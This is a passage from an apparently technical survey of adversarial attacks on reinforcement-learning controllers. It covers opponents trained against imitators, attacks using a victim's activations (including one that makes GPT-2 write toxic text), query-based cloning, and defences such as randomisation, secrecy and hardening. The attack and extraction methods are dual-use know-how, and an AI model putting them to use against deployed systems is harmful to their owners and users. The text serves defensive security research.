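where $W_V^\mu(s_0)$ is, as before, the expected discounted reward of opponent $\mu$ against victim $V$, here from the starting state $s_0$. An opponent that uses $m(s)$ could in principle compute it from $s$ itself, so the best possible opponent is no better with the model than without it. This holds even if $m(s)$ gives the victim's exact action probabilities. A model can only help the opponent learn faster, or find a good strategy that training would otherwise miss.

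If the victim chooses its actions randomly, seeing its next action would give an attacker information that even a perfect copy of the victim can't provide. For example, against a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, an attacker gains nothing from knowing the probabilities but would win every game if it knew the next move.

### Practising against imitators in simulated football

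Casper tested the first two uses in Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each controller runs a team of eleven and moves one player at a time. The controller chooses among 19 actions, such as a short pass or a slide, and a game lasts 3,000 steps. The reward is 1 for scoring a goal, -1 for conceding one, and 0.1 for carrying the ball a tenth of the way up the field.

Casper trained two victims for 20 million steps each, then fitted an imitator to each with a variant of GAIL. Three quarters of the imitator's reward was GAIL's usual reward for imitation. The rest was reward from the game, which Casper added to keep the imitator from drifting into unfamiliar situations. After 3 million steps of training, each imitator's most likely action matched its victim's 67% of the time.

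Casper then trained an opponent against each imitator for 10 million steps, without any play against the real victim. Each opponent played well against the victim from the start, and Casper trained it against the victim for another 5 million steps. For comparison, Casper also trained opponents directly against the victims for 15 million steps each.

This shows that an attacker can prepare an opponent from recordings alone. It gives much less evidence about whether the imitators had to be accurate. The two opponents that trained directly against the victims finished 11.9 and 10.8 points ahead per game, and each did about as well against the other's victim as against its own. Training against a separately trained controller therefore worked about as well as training against the victim itself, which left little for a more accurate imitator to improve.

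Casper gives a likely reason. The victims were weak, beating untrained controllers by only about three points a game, so an opponent may have needed only ordinary skill at football to beat them. In that case, practising against anyone could have helped as much as practising against an imitator. An opponent trained against an imitator of the other victim would have been a useful control, for the same reason that a study of observation attacks needs an unfitted model. With only two runs per condition, a real difference could also have gone unnoticed.

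### Forecasts with low agreement

For the forecasting experiments, Casper also built imitators with Black-box Adversarial Q Estimation (BAQE), which estimates from recordings how highly the victim rates each available action. These imitators were much less faithful: their most likely action matched the victim's only 36% and 27% of the time.

Casper trained each opponent against the real victim for 5 million steps, with a model's predictions as extra input. Opponents with the BAQE imitators showed some sign of learning faster than opponents with no model, as did opponents that received the victim's own action probabilities and value estimate. Opponents with the 67% imitators showed no clear benefit.

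This is weak evidence against the ranking. The less faithful models gave the better attacks, but the models also differed in the information they gave the opponent. A BAQE imitator supplied 19 estimated values along with its forecast, one for each action, while a 67% imitator supplied a single value for the state. The extra estimates may have more than made up for the poorer forecasts. Agreement may also exaggerate the difference between the imitators, because the 67% imitators had almost the same KL divergence from their victims as one of the BAQE imitators. And the results varied so much between runs that two runs per condition can't establish that any of the models helped.

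### The victim's outputs and its activations

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, used the same game with 20 victims. Instead of using imitators, they let opponents read information from the victim itself at every step. One group of opponents saw the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of the state's value. A second group saw its activations (the numbers its network computes internally) from the last layer before the outputs. A third group saw all of these, and a control group saw only the game. Every victim and every opponent trained for 50 million steps.

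Opponents that saw the probabilities and value did better than the control group (p = 0.006 in a one-sided test). Seeing the activations helped more. Opponents that saw them did as well after 5 million steps as the control group did after 50 million, and they stayed ahead to the end (p = 0.00001). Adding the probabilities and value to the activations made no obvious difference, which is unsurprising because the network computes both from those activations.

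The opponents that saw the victim's outputs received 19 probabilities and a value, correct in every state, as they would have from a perfect copy of the victim. Their improvement is the best evidence in these studies that an accurate forecast can help an opponent. It is far stronger than the evidence from the thesis, which had only two runs per condition and victims that had trained for less time. But the comparison is between perfect outputs and none, so we can't tell from it whether a forecast that is right 90% of the time helps more than one that is right 60% of the time.

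The advantage of activations suggests that fidelity, which compares outputs, leaves out something that matters to an opponent. Two networks can give the same probabilities in every state and have different activations, so an attacker could build a surrogate with 100% agreement and still lack the controller's activations, which helped these opponents most. A surrogate's activations also do not necessarily become more useful as its outputs become more accurate.

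It is less clear that the activations helped by revealing the victim's weaknesses. The opponents had to learn to interpret images of the pitch, and the victim's activations gave them a summary of the game that was already suited to playing football after 50 million steps of training. Any other trained player's activations might have helped nearly as much. Giving some opponents the activations of a player they were not facing would distinguish between the two explanations. The statistical tests also compare each group only with the control group, not the group given activations with the group given outputs, although the learning curves leave little doubt about which of the two did better.

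Casper and colleagues ran a related test on GPT-2, a small language model, in which the attacker altered the model's activations to make it write toxic text. Attackers that could see the activations learned faster and were ahead after 90,000 steps, but the others had caught up by 150,000 steps. In the football experiment, the lead lasted throughout training, though the control group might have caught up with more time.

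### Imitators that learn during the attack

In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) gave the opponent a prediction of the victim's next action as part of its input, and tested this in four contests between simulated robots. The prediction comes from an imitator that learns during the attack, rather than in advance, from the games the opponent plays against the victim. Its data therefore come from the situations that the current opponent brings about, which avoids one weakness of surrogates fitted to ordinary behaviour.

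The plain imitator uses GAIL to match the victim's behaviour. A second kind also receives a reward for keeping the opponent's score down, so it learns to act like a version of the victim that better resists the attack. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 rounds that each type of opponent won, with wins plus draws in brackets. The ordinary opponents had learned to play the contest, not to exploit this victim. Guo and colleagues' 2021 method trains the opponent to maximise the difference between its own reward and the victim's.

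| Contest | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method | Guo and colleagues' method | With plain imitator | With resisting imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 28 (29) | 48 (49) | 80 (80) | 85 (86) | 89 (90) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 (38) | 56 (56) | 68 (68) | 58 (58) | 67 (67) |
| Sumo Humans | 7 (7) | 22 (61) | 36 (77) | 73 (88) | 72 (87) |
| Sumo Ants | 39 (56) | 10 (41) | 2 (81) | 2 (81) | 3 (80) |

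Bui and colleagues built their attack on Guo and colleagues' method, so the last three columns show the effect of adding imitators. In Sumo Humans, where two humanoids try to knock each other down or out of a ring, the plain imitator doubled the opponent's share of wins, mostly by turning draws into wins. In You Shall Not Pass, it lowered the opponent's share of wins by ten points. In Sumo Ants, it made no difference, because the victim could easily force a draw by jumping to the ground, and all the attacks led to draws.

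Small differences in this table may not mean much. Bui and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both trained opponents with Guo and colleagues' method in these four contests, and their win rates differed by two to seven points. The resisting imitator's four-point lead over the plain one in Kick And Defend is within that range. Its nine-point lead in You Shall Not Pass is larger, but there the resisting imitator only brought the opponent's win rate back to what it would have been with no imitator.

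The comparison between the imitators bears on the question of fidelity because the resisting imitator has a reason to depart from the victim's behaviour. It earns more by avoiding those of the victim's mistakes that help the opponent. If this made it less faithful, then a less faithful model gave better attacks in two contests and equally good ones in the others. However, Bui and colleagues do not report how often either imitator matched the victim. They added the second reward partly because GAIL needs many examples and the opponent has few early in training, so the resisting imitator may have become the more accurate of the two. Their theorem about imperfect stand-ins can't settle this because it gives only a worst-case bound.

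They also blanked out the part of the trained opponents' input that described the victim, but left the forecasts in place. In Sumo Humans, the win rate of the opponent trained without an imitator fell from 36% to 1%, while the opponent with the plain imitator still won 69% of rounds. Either the forecasts carried enough information to replace a direct view of the victim, or the opponent had learned a strategy that hardly depended on the victim's movements. Removing the forecasts as well would show which explanation is right. In Kick And Defend, every win rate stayed exactly the same, even for opponents with no imitator. If the blanking worked as intended there, the opponents were winning without reacting to the victim, and a more accurate forecast of its next action could hardly have helped them.

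### Replacing the surrogate with the real victim

*Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) tests accuracy more directly. Its models were also fitted while the opponent played against the victim. One network predicts the victim's action from its observation, and another predicts the victim's next observation from the current one and both players' actions. The attacker therefore has to know what the victim observes and does, which Wu and colleagues consider realistic in games where both players observe the same scene.

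They used these models to look for small changes in the opponent's movement that would cause large changes in the victim's behaviour. Suppose that the victim next observes $o$ and takes action $a$. If the opponent had moved differently, the victim would have observed something else, which the second network predicts as $\hat o$. The surrogate $F$ then predicts how the victim would have responded. Training rewards the opponent for winning and, in addition, for making this quantity large:

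$$\lVert F(\hat o)-a\rVert_1-\lVert \hat o-o\rVert_1$$

The first term is the change in the victim's action, and the second is the change in its observation. Wu and colleagues weighted the quantity more heavily when the surrogate's gradients indicated that the opponent was influencing the victim's actions.

This resembles an observation attack, except that the opponent moves its body instead of altering the controller's input directly. The opponent depends on how the surrogate responds to changes, so errors in the surrogate should matter more here than when it is used only for forecasting. In You Shall Not Pass, the opponents won about 60% of games, compared with about 50% for opponents trained by Gleave and colleagues' method. They reached a 50% win rate after 11 million steps, while the earlier method took 20 million. In simulated Pong, they won 100% of games, compared with 90% for the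 earlier method.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the attacker's fitted surrogate with the victim's actual policy network and trained the opponents again. In both games, the win rates were about the same as with the surrogate.

The Pong result is weak evidence because the opponent was already winning every game. In You Shall Not Pass, the opponent had plenty of room to improve, and Wu and colleagues averaged over eight training runs, so a large benefit from the exact copy should have been visible. But only the model of the victim's policy was exact, so errors in predicting the next observation could have limited both versions of the attack. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often the surrogate agreed with the victim, so we can't tell whether the original attack used a poor copy or a nearly perfect one.

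Other results from You Shall Not Pass suggest that the surrogate needed to contain some real information. When Wu and colleagues chose the moments of attention at random instead of using the surrogate's gradients, the win rate fell to about 40%, below that of opponents with no model. Giving every moment the same weight produced a win rate of about 50%. Opponents also did worse than those with no model when Euclidean distance was used both to measure error in fitting the two networks and to score the change in the victim's action. This could mean that badly fitted models mislead an opponent, but switching to Euclidean distance also changed the attack's objective, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

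Together these results are consistent with a curve that rises and then levels off, where a useless model hurts the attack, a reasonable one helps, and a perfect one helps no more than a reasonable one. Two or three points are too few to establish that shape. An opponent that keeps playing the real victim can correct for the surrogate's errors, which an attacker with only a copy can't do. If the surrogate suggests a movement that doesn't work, the opponent loses games and learns to stop making it.

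### Estimating what the victim values

Gong and colleagues' attack trains a surrogate network to estimate the victim's value function, but does not try to predict the victim's actions. After each step, the attacker moves the network's estimate for the current state towards the victim's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The attacker must therefore know the victim's rewards, which Gong and colleagues consider reasonable because the rules of an environment are usually public.

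They used the network to guide exploration, on the theory that an opponent wins by leading the victim into unfamiliar situations. Let $\phi(s)$ be the activations of the value network's last hidden layer in state $s$. A second network $g$ has random weights that never change, and a third, $\hat g$, learns to predict its output. The opponent receives a bonus of

$$\lVert \hat g(\phi(s))-g(\phi(s))\rVert^2$$

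which is large in states unlike those that $\hat g$ has learned from. To test whether the victim's values mattered, Gong and colleagues also computed the bonus from the raw observation instead of $\phi(s)$. The table gives average win rates over five training runs, in percent, with Guo and colleagues' method as the starting point. Run To Goal Ants is a race between two four-legged robots, and StarCraft II is a strategy game.

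| Contest | No bonus | Bonus from raw observations | Bonus from the value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 76 | 79 | 84 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66 | 71 | 76 |
| Sumo Humans | 43 | 44 | 46 |
| Sumo Ants | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Run To Goal Ants | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| StarCraft II | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Using the value network instead of raw observations raised the win rate by an average of 4.8 points across the six contests. (The paper gives 5.8, which is the total gain divided by five.) More than half of the gain came from Run To Goal Ants, where the earlier method had barely worked.

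Gong and colleagues attribute the gain to information about the victim, but the surrogate value network may have added little new information. They treat the five robot contests as zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The victim's value in any state is then the negative of the opponent's, and PPO already trains a network to estimate the opponent's value from the same games. The surrogate therefore amounts to a second copy of that network with the sign reversed. Only StarCraft II was not zero-sum, so the victim's values could have added something new only there, where the opponents were already winning 96% of games.

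A simpler explanation is that a trained network's activations are better for judging novelty than raw observations, which contain hundreds of numbers, many irrelevant to who wins. Computing the bonus from the opponent's own value network would test this. As with the football players' activations, the benefit may come from a useful description of the game rather than from knowledge of the victim. The experiment also only compares using a value network with not using one, so it doesn't show whether a more accurate network would have produced stronger opponents.

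### Measured accuracy and random teammates

Saleh and colleagues' study of a Cologne junction gives the accuracy of its surrogates, but it can't replace a test with opponents because its attacker sent false reports, while an adversarial policy would have to create real queues by driving.

Research on opponents has continued without focusing on such measurements. For example, *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines large language models with a method for identifying critical states. Identifying these states requires information that Inkawhich and colleagues' imitators in the Atari games did not have.

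Experiments in which an attacker takes over one member of a cooperative team need an additional baseline in which that member acts at random, because the team also loses the member's help. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that making a single member act at random was enough to raise the team's failure rate sharply. A hostile teammate trained with an excellent model of the others could therefore cause many failures while doing little more damage than a random one. This baseline serves the same purpose as noise of equal size in experiments on observation attacks.

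## Whether keeping the controller hidden protects it

An owner who worries about attacks through a copy may decide to keep the controller's parameters, training method or responses secret. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. Hiding the controller lowers the fidelity of the copies that attackers can make.
2. Attacks worked out on less faithful copies do less harm.
3. The controller loses little of its own performance by being harder to copy.

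The argument fails if attackers can copy a hidden controller anyway, or if they don't need a good copy. It is also much less appealing if the controller has to perform badly to stay hidden.

### Copying a controller from its answers

*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) considers an attacker who can send the controller any list of numbers and see which action comes back. She doesn't know the environment, the reward, what the input numbers mean or what range they normally take. The range matters because a clone fitted to unrealistic inputs learns little about how the controller behaves in use.

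The attacker starts by guessing that every input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In each round, she draws inputs from her current guess, records the victim's actions and fits a clone to them. She then trains a second network to tell the clone's actions from the victim's, and shifts her guess towards the inputs where the two are easiest to tell apart. The method assumes that a controller behaves simply on inputs unlike its training data, so a clone makes larger errors on realistic inputs. Zhuang and colleagues checked this on 600 guessed distributions. The clone's error tended to be larger when the guess was closer to the real inputs, with rank correlations between error and distance of −0.78 to −0.84.

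They tested the method on three simulated walking robots. The table gives the clone's return as a percentage of the victim's, averaged over five runs.

| Robot | 2 million queries | 5 million | 10 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 55 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Walker2D | 32 | 36 | 97 | 97 |
| HalfCheetah | 31 | 40 | 40 | 64 |

Clones of robot-arm controllers published by third-party developers matched the original controllers' return on a reaching task. They got about 80% of it when picking up and placing an object, but never more than 24% when sliding an object to a target. In the sliding task the arm acts briefly and then waits, so the clones mostly learned to wait.

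These figures describe how well the clones did the task. Zhuang and colleagues did not report how often a clone's actions matched the victim's or use the clones to work out attacks. The method also needs many queries. If the owner allowed ten queries per second, 5 million would take about six days and 50 million nearly two months.

Limiting queries doesn't help against an attacker who only watches the controller. Behzadan and Hsu made useful copies of CartPole controllers from a few thousand recorded steps, and the attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* needed only 20 recorded episodes. But the 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues notes that there are still few extraction attacks on controllers, and those described here copied controllers for simulated tasks, so it is too early to conclude that every controller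 is easy to copy.

### Random answers to strange questions

Zhuang and colleagues' countermeasure relies on the range of realistic inputs, which the owner knows and the attacker does not. Inside that range the controller answers normally, so users who send realistic inputs notice no difference. Outside it, the controller gives a random action, because refusing to answer would reveal where the range ends. For clones made with 50 million queries, the countermeasure cut the clone's return, as a percentage of the victim's, from 98% to 0% for Hopper, from 101% to 7% for Walker2D and from 47% to 4% for HalfCheetah.

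This protection depends on keeping the range secret. Zhuang and colleagues found that ordinary cloning works well once the attacker has a rough description of the real inputs, which she might get from a sensor's manual or a simulator. She could also send the same input twice. Their victims always give the same answer to the same in-range input, so a changed answer would show that the input is out of range. They suggest treating each out-of-range input as if it were some point inside the range, but they did not test this.

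The owner should also apply the check only to outside queries. If it covered the robot's own sensors too, an attacker who could alter observations could make the robot act at random just by pushing one reading out of range, even without a copy of the controller.

### Random choices between good actions

Behzadan and Hsu suggested making the controller's everyday behaviour less predictable. In states where several actions are nearly as good as the best one, the controller would choose among them at random. Their text limits the choice to actions that lose less than a tolerated amount, $\Omega_{\max}$. The algorithm printed with it has the inequality the wrong way round. It admits an action $a'$ when $Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a')\ge\Omega_{\max}$, where $a^*$ is the best action, so a controller that followed it would mix its best action with its worst mistakes. The intended rule is

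$$Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a')<\Omega_{\max}$$

*Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2021) describes a controller that takes the best action with probability $\delta$ and otherwise picks at random among the other actions whose loss is within a tolerance $\rho$. If there are no such actions, it takes the best one.

The cost is easy to bound. Each step loses at most $(1-\delta)\rho$ on average, so the discounted return falls by at most

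$$\frac{(1-\delta)\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

One CartPole setting was $\delta=0.7$ and $\rho=0.01$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this gives a bound of 0.3, while keeping the pole up forever is worth 100. The bound assumes correct Q-values, but learned Q-values always have some error. In practice, the randomised CartPole controllers kept the pole up for at least 1,938 of the 2,000 steps in ten episodes, so the loss of performance seems acceptable here.

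The benefit to the owner is less clear. Piazza and Behzadan found that imitators trained on randomised recordings of CartPole and two Atari games generally scored lower early in training than imitators of the original controllers. They did not measure fidelity or try any attacks. They estimate that an attacker who can return to a state needs $1/\delta$ observations on average to see the best action there, which is only about 1.4 at $\delta=0.7$.

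The rule has a more basic problem as a defense against attacks. When the pole is about to fall, one push is much better than the other, so the rule has no admissible alternative and the controller always takes the better action. Because the randomness hides the controller's preferences only where they hardly matter, the recordings stay accurate in the states where a mistake is serious, and those are the states an attacker most wants to know about.

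Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, instead train a group of near-optimal controllers together so that an observer who clones their combined behaviour gets a poor controller. This would protect the owner's investment, but a clone that plays badly may still reveal which input changes the originals are sensitive to. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* also suggests, but does not test, detecting the query patterns typical of imitation and keeping a new training algorithm secret.

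### What a loss of fidelity buys

If one of these defences does lower the attacker's fidelity, how much that helps depends on how the success rate of attacks changes with fidelity. Take a controller with two equally common actions, so that a copy that guesses at random agrees with it 50% of the time. The success rate might rise steadily from 0% at 50% fidelity to 80% for a perfect copy, or it might reach 80% at only 60% fidelity and then stay level.

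| Fidelity of the copy | Success on the steady curve | Success on the early-flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 72% | 80% |
| 75% | 40% | 80% |
| 60% | 16% | 80% |
| 55% | 8% | 40% |

On the steady curve, cutting fidelity from 95% to 75% prevents 32 attacks in every hundred, and cutting it from 60% to 55% prevents 8. On the curve that flattens early, the first cut prevents none and the second prevents 40, so a defence doesn't help until it reduces the attacker almost to guessing.

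Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole results show something like both curves, although the experiments varied the amount of data rather than fidelity. Halving the largest set of recordings weakened the attack a lot against the DQN victim but hardly at all against the A2C victim. An owner would have had no obvious way to predict which would happen.

Both curves also start from zero, which favors the defender, because real attackers have options that need no copy of the victim. Secrecy can't push their success below what those options achieve. At the Cologne junction, for example, hiding the controller would not have helped, because the attacker had an equally good rule that needed no copy. The protection from secrecy also depends on the attack method. In the Pong experiments in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, secrecy was much more effective against FGSM than against the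 paper's own attack, so an owner who had tested only FGSM would have overestimated the protection.

### The value of concealing a defence

Fenaux and colleagues measure how much a defender gains by hiding whether an image classifier has been hardened against attacks. They model this as a game in which the defender deploys an ordinary or a hardened classifier, and the attacker uses an ordinary or a hardened surrogate to compute her changes to the images. Her payoff is the percentage of images that the defender's classifier misclassifies. For one attack, on photographs in 1,000 classes, the payoffs were as follows.

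| | Defender's classifier is ordinary | Defender's classifier is hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's surrogate is ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attacker's surrogate is hardened | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender has to announce the choice, hardening is better. The attacker then uses a hardened surrogate and gets 36.41. If the defender can keep the choice secret, both sides do best by choosing at random. Let $q$ be the probability that the defender deploys the ordinary classifier. The attacker can't gain by favouring either surrogate when

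$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=34.84q+36.41(1-q)$$

which gives $q\approx0.215$. Her payoff is then 36.07, so secrecy is worth 0.34 percentage points. The attacker, for her part, should use an ordinary surrogate about 5% of the time.

Fenaux and colleagues solved this game for nine attacks on two sets of images. Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose the best attack as well as the surrogate, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on the 1,000-class photographs and not at all on the ten-class ones. Hardening the classifier helped far more. In the game above, a defender who openly switches from the ordinary classifier to the hardened one lowers the attacker's payoff by almost 22 points.

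Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can damage security. But the 0.34 points come from the defender choosing a classifier at random, and the defender could publish the odds. With $q$ at 0.215, the attacker gets 36.07 whichever surrogate she picks, even if she knows $q$. The defender only has to conceal which classifier is currently in use. The open version of the game looks worse for the defender because the researchers allow only a fixed choice of classifier there.

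This result also provides little evidence about the effect of hiding parameters, since the attacker doesn't have them in either version of the game. Hiding them can matter a great deal, as it did for the diffusion policy in Kalra and colleagues' cube-lifting experiments.

### Attacks that learn from the hidden controller

An attacker may not need a copy of the controller. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2026) presents an attack that feeds the victim false observations to make it carry out a task of the attacker's choosing, such as opening a window that it was trained to close. The attacker trains a network to choose these observations. Like an adversarial policy, the network learns by trial and error against the real victim, without access to the victim's gradients.

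The attacking network's reward comes from a second network, which compares the victim's behavior with demonstrations of the attacker's chosen task. Yamabe and colleagues used 20 demonstrations, and four worked almost as well. The attacker sees the victim's actions in one version and only the states in the other. The table gives the share of attempts in which a simulated robot arm completed the attacker's task, averaged over ten tasks. Two earlier methods, SA-RL and PA-AD, also train an attacking network but need a reward function for the attacker's task.

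| Attack | Access to the victim | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 2% |
| PGD, one step at a time | Parameters | 11% |
| PA-AD | Parameters | 39% |
| SA-RL | Observations and actions | 58% |
| New attack | Observations and actions | 58% |
| New attack | Observations only | 55% |

Hiding the victim's actions lowered success by three points. Attackers with the controller's parameters did worse than attackers without them, because the attack method mattered more than access to the parameters. Those with the parameters used PGD, which looks for the false observation that best produces the desired action at the current step and ignores what happens afterwards. These results are averages over tasks that differed widely, and the new attack always succeeded on three of them and never on one.

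The attacker still has to run the controller many times while altering its observations. An owner who can prevent these trial runs has a defence against this method, whether or not the parameters stay secret.

Keeping the parameters secret also protected the controller better when it received images. In a small maze, the attacker tried to raise the score of a controller that its developers had deliberately held to a moderate level. The highest possible score was about 0.96. The new attack raised the score from 0.44 to 0.94 when the controller received coordinates, but only from 0.37 to 0.48 when it received images. PA-AD, which had access to the parameters, reached 0.92 with images. Yamabe and colleagues explain that an image has so many numbers to alter that the attacking network struggles to learn. An attacker might therefore benefit from running PA-AD on a faithful copy of the controller,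 but Yamabe and colleagues did not try this.

### Hardening as the alternative

Yamabe and colleagues also propose a defence. They weight a training penalty like the one Zhang and colleagues had used by $\gamma^t$ at step $t$, so early steps count most. They justify this with a bound on how much an attacker can gain, whatever she wants the victim to do. The bound adds up the KL divergences between the victim's normal and altered behaviour, with the same weights $\gamma^t$. An early change of action matters more because it affects everything that follows.

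The table averages their results over the same ten tasks. The middle column is the victim's reward on its own task without an attack. The last column is its reward on the attacker's task under whichever attack worked best, so a lower number is better for the owner.

| Controller | Own task | Attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 4,545 | 3,234 |
| Same penalty at every step | 3,510 | 765 |
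| Penalty weighted towards early steps | 4,244 | 1,500 |

The weighted penalty cut the attacker's reward by more than half and reduced the controller's by 7%. The uniform penalty protected the controller better but reduced its reward by 23%. Hiding the controller's actions from the new attack lowered the attacker's average reward by only 4%.

The weighted penalty was not reliable on every task. It gave no protection when the attacker wanted a drawer closed. The uniform penalty worked almost perfectly against that attack but halved the controller's reward on its own task. On a handle-pressing task, the paper's summary gives 1,928 as the most an attack achieved against the weighted version, but its full results include an attack that reached 4,067. The average above uses the higher figure.

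Hardening a model against attacks can also make it harder to keep secret. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested whether adversarial training makes image classifiers easier to extract. They queried each classifier with unrelated photographs and trained a surrogate with a different architecture on the probabilities the classifier returned. These are the rates at which the surrogates agreed with the original classifiers of house numbers.

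| Victim | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 72.0% | 84.8% |
| Adversarially trained (eight versions) | 59.7–65.8% | 72.6–78.7% | 84.6–87.4% |

The hardened classifiers were easier to copy than the ordinary one, mainly when the attacker had few queries. At 50,000 queries the difference was under three points, and one hardened version was slightly harder to copy.

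Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of hardened classifiers resisted altered images better than copies of ordinary ones did. This could help an attacker, since Fenaux and colleagues found that hardened surrogates are usually better for attacking hardened victims, but Khaled and colleagues did not test whether attacks made using the copies fooled the victims. They suggest that the copies resisted partly because the altered images had been designed to fool the victims. If so, some of the copies' apparent robustness is only the failure of those images to transfer from the victims to the copies.

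Hardening a controller can still be worthwhile even if it makes the controller easier to copy, because an accurate copy helps an attacker only to the extent that it reveals weaknesses. In the demonstration-guided experiments, some hardened robot controllers withstood attacks even though the attacker's models fitted them well.

### The case for openness

Hiding a controller leaves its weaknesses in place and can keep people who would report them from finding them. Because other researchers had published their hardened classifiers, Fenaux and colleagues could use them to discover that earlier evaluations had badly underestimated transfer attacks on such models by using only ordinary surrogates. On ten-class photographs, the strongest attack through an ordinary surrogate lowered hardened classifiers' accuracy by 4.6 points, while the strongest through a hardened surrogate lowered it by 17.2.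 Without this study, attackers could still have found this out, while defenders would have gone on relying on the lower figure.

Weak tests can be just as misleading for controllers. A developer who tried only random noise on Yamabe and colleagues' robot arms would have seen the attacker's task completed 2% of the time and might have judged the arms safe. Developers can run stronger tests on their own controllers without publishing them. For example, Casper and colleagues tested controllers in simulated football against opponents that had access to the controllers' internal activations. Publishing a controller adds testers who have different ideas about how to attack it and no stake in a good result.

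Whether publishing the parameters is worth the risk depends on whether the developer can repair a fault and update the controllers in use before someone exploits it. If updates are slow, publishing the parameters of a controller like the cube-lifting diffusion policy would give attackers a large advantage until the repairs arrived. The developer could instead give the parameters to chosen outside testers and harden the controller against what they find before deciding whether to publish.
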